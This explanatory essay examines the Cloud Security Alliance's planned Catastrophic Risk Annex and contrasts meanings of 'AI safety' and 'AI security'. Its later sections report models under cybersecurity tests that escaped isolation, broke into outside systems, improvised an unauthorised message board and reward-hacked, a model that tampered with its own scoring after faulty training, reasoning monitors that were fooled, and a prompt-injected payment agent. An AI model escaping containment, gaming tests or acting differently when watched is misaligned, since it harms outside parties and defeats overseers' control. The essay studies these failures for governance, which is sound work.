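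Next, CSA plans to identify the existing controls that matter most for catastrophic risk and add new ones where there are gaps. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), an unsigned article, the new controls will cover limits on autonomy, the tools an AI system may use, and containment. The article explains that they are needed because many existing controls are too abstract to validate, or too static to capture what a system does while it is running.

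The Annex would therefore ask for evidence such as logs, the results of attacks by testers, and emergency drills. A company could satisfy a vague control with a document that describes a kill switch. Under the Annex, an assessor would want to see the switch work under pressure, for instance by stopping a busy agent and checking that every task it had started stopped too. CSA also wants to test rollback, which means undoing what a system has done. Rollback is easy for a changed file, but restoring a database wouldn't get the furniture maker's money back from a fraudster.

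CSA then wants to test the controls in pilot audits at AI laboratories, cloud providers and other companies, and revise them based on what it finds. It will also have to train assessors, since few auditors have experience judging an agent's behaviour. Finally, it plans to launch a standard and publish companies' results in the STAR registry, along with a report on the state of catastrophic risk controls.

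Under the April timetable, CSA would draft controls from June to September 2026, work out how to test them by December, run the pilots in the first half of 2027, and open the registry in the second half. By the end of July, CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page gave a looser schedule, with drafting in "2026–2027", pilot audits in 2027, and the same end date of December 2027.

CSA has also given inconsistent accounts of its progress on the Annex. The project page described a group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security as already at work. A few days later, on 5 August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in a press release that the group "will convene". In the same release, Reavis said that organisations need "practical frameworks they can implement", "not just theoretical discussions about risk". In late November the CSAI Foundation said the project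 was still defining its controls, and the foundation's three newest publications were about other subjects. So at the end of 2026 the Annex seems to be a funded plan, with no finished controls for an auditor to use.

### Does early governance carry over to stronger AI?

Reavis claimed in early 2024 that governance built now would help with more powerful AI later, and part of this claim is easy to accept. CSA already has a registry that buyers know and auditors who work with it, and nobody could create those quickly in an emergency. Basic security should also stay useful. One of the escapes that Mogull discussed happened through a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm, and auditors have been looking for misconfigurations for decades.

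The controls themselves are less certain to carry over. An auditor checks for known safeguards against anticipated failures, but a very capable system may fail in some other way. Reavis's own statements support this objection. He told Vizard that new models would have "emergent capabilities that we can't predict", and in March 2026 he wrote that any static framework for AI would quickly go out of date.

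Researchers don't agree on a list of failures either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to sort the largest risks and calls their coverage "fairly subjective". One scheme separates accidents and misuse from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Another sorts risks by who is accountable, from diffuse responsibility to weapons made by states. A panel would probably write different controls depending on which list it started from.

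A capable system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. If an agent can recognise a kill-switch drill, it might stop in the drill but not in a real emergency, and the auditor would certify a switch that doesn't work. Tests can mislead even if the agent isn't deceitful. Reavis reported a "significant" gap between agents' behaviour in controlled tests and over long periods of real work, and he thought people could see it only by running the agents.

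The Annex is CSA's reply to much of this. It is meant to find controls that the matrix lacks, and the pilot audits let CSA find out whether a control works before making it part of a standard. Continuous monitoring could catch changes that a yearly audit would miss. Some controls also work even when the list of possible failures is incomplete. For example, an agent with no route to the internet can't use it for fraud or for any misuse that the experts didn't list.

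That last argument is good, but it has limits. Companies want agents because agents can move money and change systems, so companies won't isolate them completely. Isolation that works for today's agent may also fail to contain a more capable one.

Tests also provide little evidence about rare events, and CSA says the Annex is for the "highest-impact, lowest-probability risks". If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb is that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An agent that stays contained in 300 tests could therefore still escape about once in every hundred attempts. To lower that limit to one in a million, CSA would need about three million tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to that agent under those conditions.

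Reavis wrote in April that computer programming had changed radically in 12 months, and the Annex will take about 18 months. Companies may have replaced the models in the pilot audits by the time the standard comes out, so CSA would have to keep repeating the tests. CSA calls its closing report "inaugural", which suggests others will follow, but the published phases don't include retesting on newer models.

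Customer pressure made STAR work for cloud computing, but it may carry over least to catastrophic AI risk. Like the rejected loan applicant, most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no contract to withhold.

Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (May 2026) raised a related worry. The first companies in the AI registry were predictable ones, such as Anthropic and Microsoft, while the specialist firms that sell security tools for agents were missing. For catastrophic risk, it would matter more if the developer of a very powerful model didn't join. CSA can't make such a company join, but governments or large buyers could.

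## How his usage compares with that of alignment researchers

With the Catastrophic Risk Annex, CSA has entered a field where many people already use "AI safety", often more narrowly than Reavis does. Alignment researchers don't all use the term the same way, and their usage has changed over the past ten years.

### From accidents to oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues used "AI safety" for the risk of accidents. They defined an accident as a case where a system built for a task its designer had in mind produces harmful and unexpected results. They supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but treated these as separate concerns and did not discuss them.

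"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. This is "reward hacking", which means scoring well by a trick that defeats the purpose of the score. The paper also considers how to stop the robot from trying dangerous experiments, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, how it would cope in a building unlike the one it trained in, and how people could supervise it without checking everything it does. These problems can arise without an attacker or a superintelligent machine, and the paper says that bringing in such machines could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

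Other researchers have defined AI safety more broadly. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Hendrycks and colleagues included monitoring and "systemic safety", which concerns the wider setting in which people use an AI system. Their examples include cyberattacks that AI makes worse, which were also the first item on Reavis's list in January 2023.

Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the AI Safety Initiative's founding partners. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The first behaviour it lists is being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of its development. A broadly safe model doesn't deceive the people it works for, acts the same whether or not it thinks they are testing it, and doesn't resist when an authorised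 person corrects it or shuts it down. It may object openly, and may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent.

Ethics comes second, as a separate item, and safety should generally win if the two conflict. The reason is that training is unreliable and nobody can yet verify whether a model has good values. That leaves four possibilities:

| | The model accepts oversight | The model resists oversight |
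|---|---|---|
| **Good values** | Little is lost | Things may go well, but by luck |
| **Bad values** | People can step in before a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Accepting oversight is the better bet in both rows. But the argument depends on the overseers, and Askell and colleagues concede that a fully obedient AI would be dangerous because it would behave only as well as its developer.

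"Safe" in this sense describes a model's disposition, while Reavis mostly applies the word to what an organisation does. A bank could use a broadly safe model for redlining. Another bank could treat its applicants fairly, protect their data and explain every decision while using a model that would resist shutdown if it had the chance.

The two usages overlap in places. Askell and colleagues also describe a wider kind of safety, which means avoiding large-scale catastrophes caused by a model's mistakes, its values or people's misuse of it. They warn that an unhelpful answer is never automatically "safe", much as Reavis did after his agent stopped posting. Their idea of oversight also relies on security, Reavis's profession, because somebody has to protect the model from people with no right to control it. If thieves steal Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, Claude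 no longer has to support the thieves' attempts to control it.

Reavis probably came closest to alignment in 2023, with his remark about raising a good AI child. Askell and colleagues make the same comparison, but add that Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial interest in how Claude turns out. Reavis was arguing for best practices that developers could learn from, whereas Askell and colleagues are trying to give a model good values directly.

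### Drawing the line by intention or by harm

In the 2025 paper *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff separate safety from security by whether anyone meant to cause the harm. Huang drew much the same distinction but gave a less clear reason for it.

Suppose Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, so she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed. But a checksum doesn't stop Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum to match. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against Eve. The message changes in both cases, but the right defence depends on whether somebody is trying to change it.

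On this view, safety covers bias, misaligned goals, and the risk of human extinction from a malfunctioning AI, while security covers poisoned training data and prompt injection.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security separately, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. Under these definitions, using a chatbot to write malware is a safety problem, while stealing the chatbot's source code is a security problem. The boundary isn't strict, because the report, in describing its scope, cites a 2023 declaration by governments that lists cybersecurity among the "safety risks" of advanced AI.

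This definition is the closest to Reavis's usage, since it covers both misuse and malfunction. But Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems. They left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered and Reavis had discussed with Vizard. They meant the report to complement other bodies' work on such problems, though their definition of safety would still cover a lending model that discriminates by mistake.

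### Three ordinary cases and a strange one

The table applies three of these senses to four cases. Reavis has discussed something like the first case, but the other entries in his column are inferences from his interviews and posts.

| Case | Reavis's sense | Alignment researchers' sense | Division by intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lending model learns bias from old data | Safety, mainly as responsible use | Usually a separate problem of fairness | Safety |
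| An attacker plants the same bias | Security, with the same duty to applicants | Mainly security | Security, causing a safety failure |
| Instructions hidden in a document mislead an agent | Security | Security, and partly alignment | Security, made worse by a safety flaw |
| Models under test enter real companies' systems | Probably both | Alignment, made possible by poor security | Unclear, since no person attacked |

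Suppose a bank's model rejects 40% of applicants from one district and 20% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. A fairness test would find the gap but wouldn't show whether old lending decisions or an attacker had caused it. The bank needs to know the cause because, while it needs better data if old decisions are responsible, after an attack it must also find out how the attacker got in and what else he changed. The rejected applicants need a fair decision either way, and an advantage of Reavis's broad usage is that it covers the bank's duty to put things right before it knows who is at fault.

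The 2016 definition of an accident could cover the first case too. The bank wanted to predict who would repay but got a harmful result it didn't expect, and it had used poor training data, which Amodei and colleagues list as a cause of accidents. They seem to have set fairness aside more to divide up the work than because it fell outside their definition. Their categories also apply to ordinary products. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of them to real uses of AI and looks for aspects of the problems that existing frameworks miss.

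The third case is the dishonest supplier who hid instructions in a £4,000 invoice. This is prompt injection, which is a security problem when judged by intent. But Lin, Sun and Shroff add that a model is easier to manipulate if its training has made it too trusting, and they count that as a safety flaw. Askell and colleagues distinguish a model's "principals", the people whose instructions it should give weight to, from third parties. The furniture maker is a principal, but the agent followed instructions from the supplier, a third party.

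The label can affect who fixes the problem. If the furniture maker calls the problem security, it will probably lower the payment limit or add another check. If the model's developer calls it alignment, it may train the model to be harder to trick, which would help all of the developer's customers. Both fixes are needed, since a better-trained model can still make mistakes and a lower limit still allows small thefts.

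### The models that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests required the models to attack something, but nobody had asked them to attack those companies, and no outsider had broken into the laboratories.

OpenAI (2026) announced its case on 21 July as a "security incident". Its models had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks and named reward hacking as a main cause, because the models were looking for ways to cheat on the test. The models also rarely gave up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks,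 and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission.

Anthropic changed its assessment in a similar way. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The company judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

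On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which also covered a fourth incident. Anthropic said its first account had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had since rerun the model from the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original record with clearer signs that the target was real. It usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless.

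In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was cautious about applying these rates outside a simulation. It found no attempt to conceal the attacks and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is good evidence that the models had bad judgment, but it doesn't show that they were secretly working against their developers.

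These incidents are hard to classify if safety and security are divided by intention. The possible adversaries that Lin, Sun and Shroff list are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders, all of whom are people. An intruder got into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials, which is a security breach by any ordinary standard. For OpenAI, the same event was unintended behaviour by its own system, which falls under safety.

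The Cloud Security Alliance's commentary focused on containment. Its unsigned *Four AI Escapes* (2026) treats the incidents as failures in how laboratories isolate and govern their tests. Mogull treated them as industrial accidents, drawing a comparison to chemical plants. Alignment researchers had also used the word "accident" in 2016, but Mogull was more interested in the harm to outsiders than in what had gone wrong inside the models. He expected governments to step in if such incidents continued and the laboratories couldn't demonstrate control.

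Reavis wrote neither commentary. His three questions about agents suggest that he would start with their permissions and how people monitor them, which would have helped a lot. Anthropic itself believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

It also gives reasons to work on the models. Isolation can fail, and then the model's behavior matters. Monitoring can fail too. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Other monitors caught it. So a company that uses one AI system to supervise another needs to check that the supervisor doesn't simply accept what it reads.

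### A safety institute becomes a security institute

The UK government made the opposite change on 14 February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

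People disagreed about how much had changed. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. AI Now, a research institute, pointed to the UK body's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards defence and national security.

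Kyle (2025) gave more detail ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute therefore kept a central concern of alignment researchers after dropping "safety" from its name. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic noted.

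The words "safety" and "security" are a poor guide to what CSA and the British institute each do. CSA is a security organisation that chose the word "safety" and included bias in its scope, but it has written few controls for a model that goes wrong by itself. The British institute studies how models behave, though it chose the word "security" and dropped bias from its scope.

### Does the wide use of "safety" do any harm?

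One objection to using "safety" so widely is that ordinary security work can be mistaken for alignment work. Lin, Sun and Shroff think, more generally, that loose terminology makes it harder to match solutions to risks, and that a clear distinction would help funders decide what to fund. They don't mention CSA, but the worry applies to it. A donor who wanted to keep powerful AI under human control could fund an "AI safety" programme and end up paying mostly for controls on encryption and laptops. Coefficient Giving avoided this by funding the Catastrophic Risk Annex specifically. An employer might also expect a "Trusted AI Safety Expert" to know how to investigate a model like Mythos 5, although the certificate mainly covers governance and security.

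Lin, Sun and Shroff accept that a broad meaning can also be useful in public debate and in policies that address many risks at once. They want safety engineers to work in the same teams as cybersecurity experts, lawyers and social scientists. A shared name might help bring those people together, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Anthropic's account of its own training is better evidence that auditors and security staff can help. Models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% as faulty, and restored those only after fixing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

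Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks to see how much such tasks matter. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own scoring. The same model misbehaved less before this training, which makes the faulty tasks a likely cause. Anthropic suspects that the faults it had missed contributed to the real incidents, but it hasn't shown that they did.

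Much of this is familiar to an auditor, who would ask who can approve a change, who can dismiss a warning, and whether anyone checks those decisions afterwards. An auditor could therefore help with alignment without knowing how to align a model. But calling the existing controls "safety" would not be enough, because the audit team would also need someone who can recognise a task that rewards cheating and a control that requires checking for such tasks.

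The wide meaning does little harm when a speaker explains what it covers, as Reavis did with Vizard. The risk is greater on a certificate or digital badge, where the word appears without explanation. CSA could reduce that risk by stating on each one whether anyone has tested how the model behaves when no one is attacking it.
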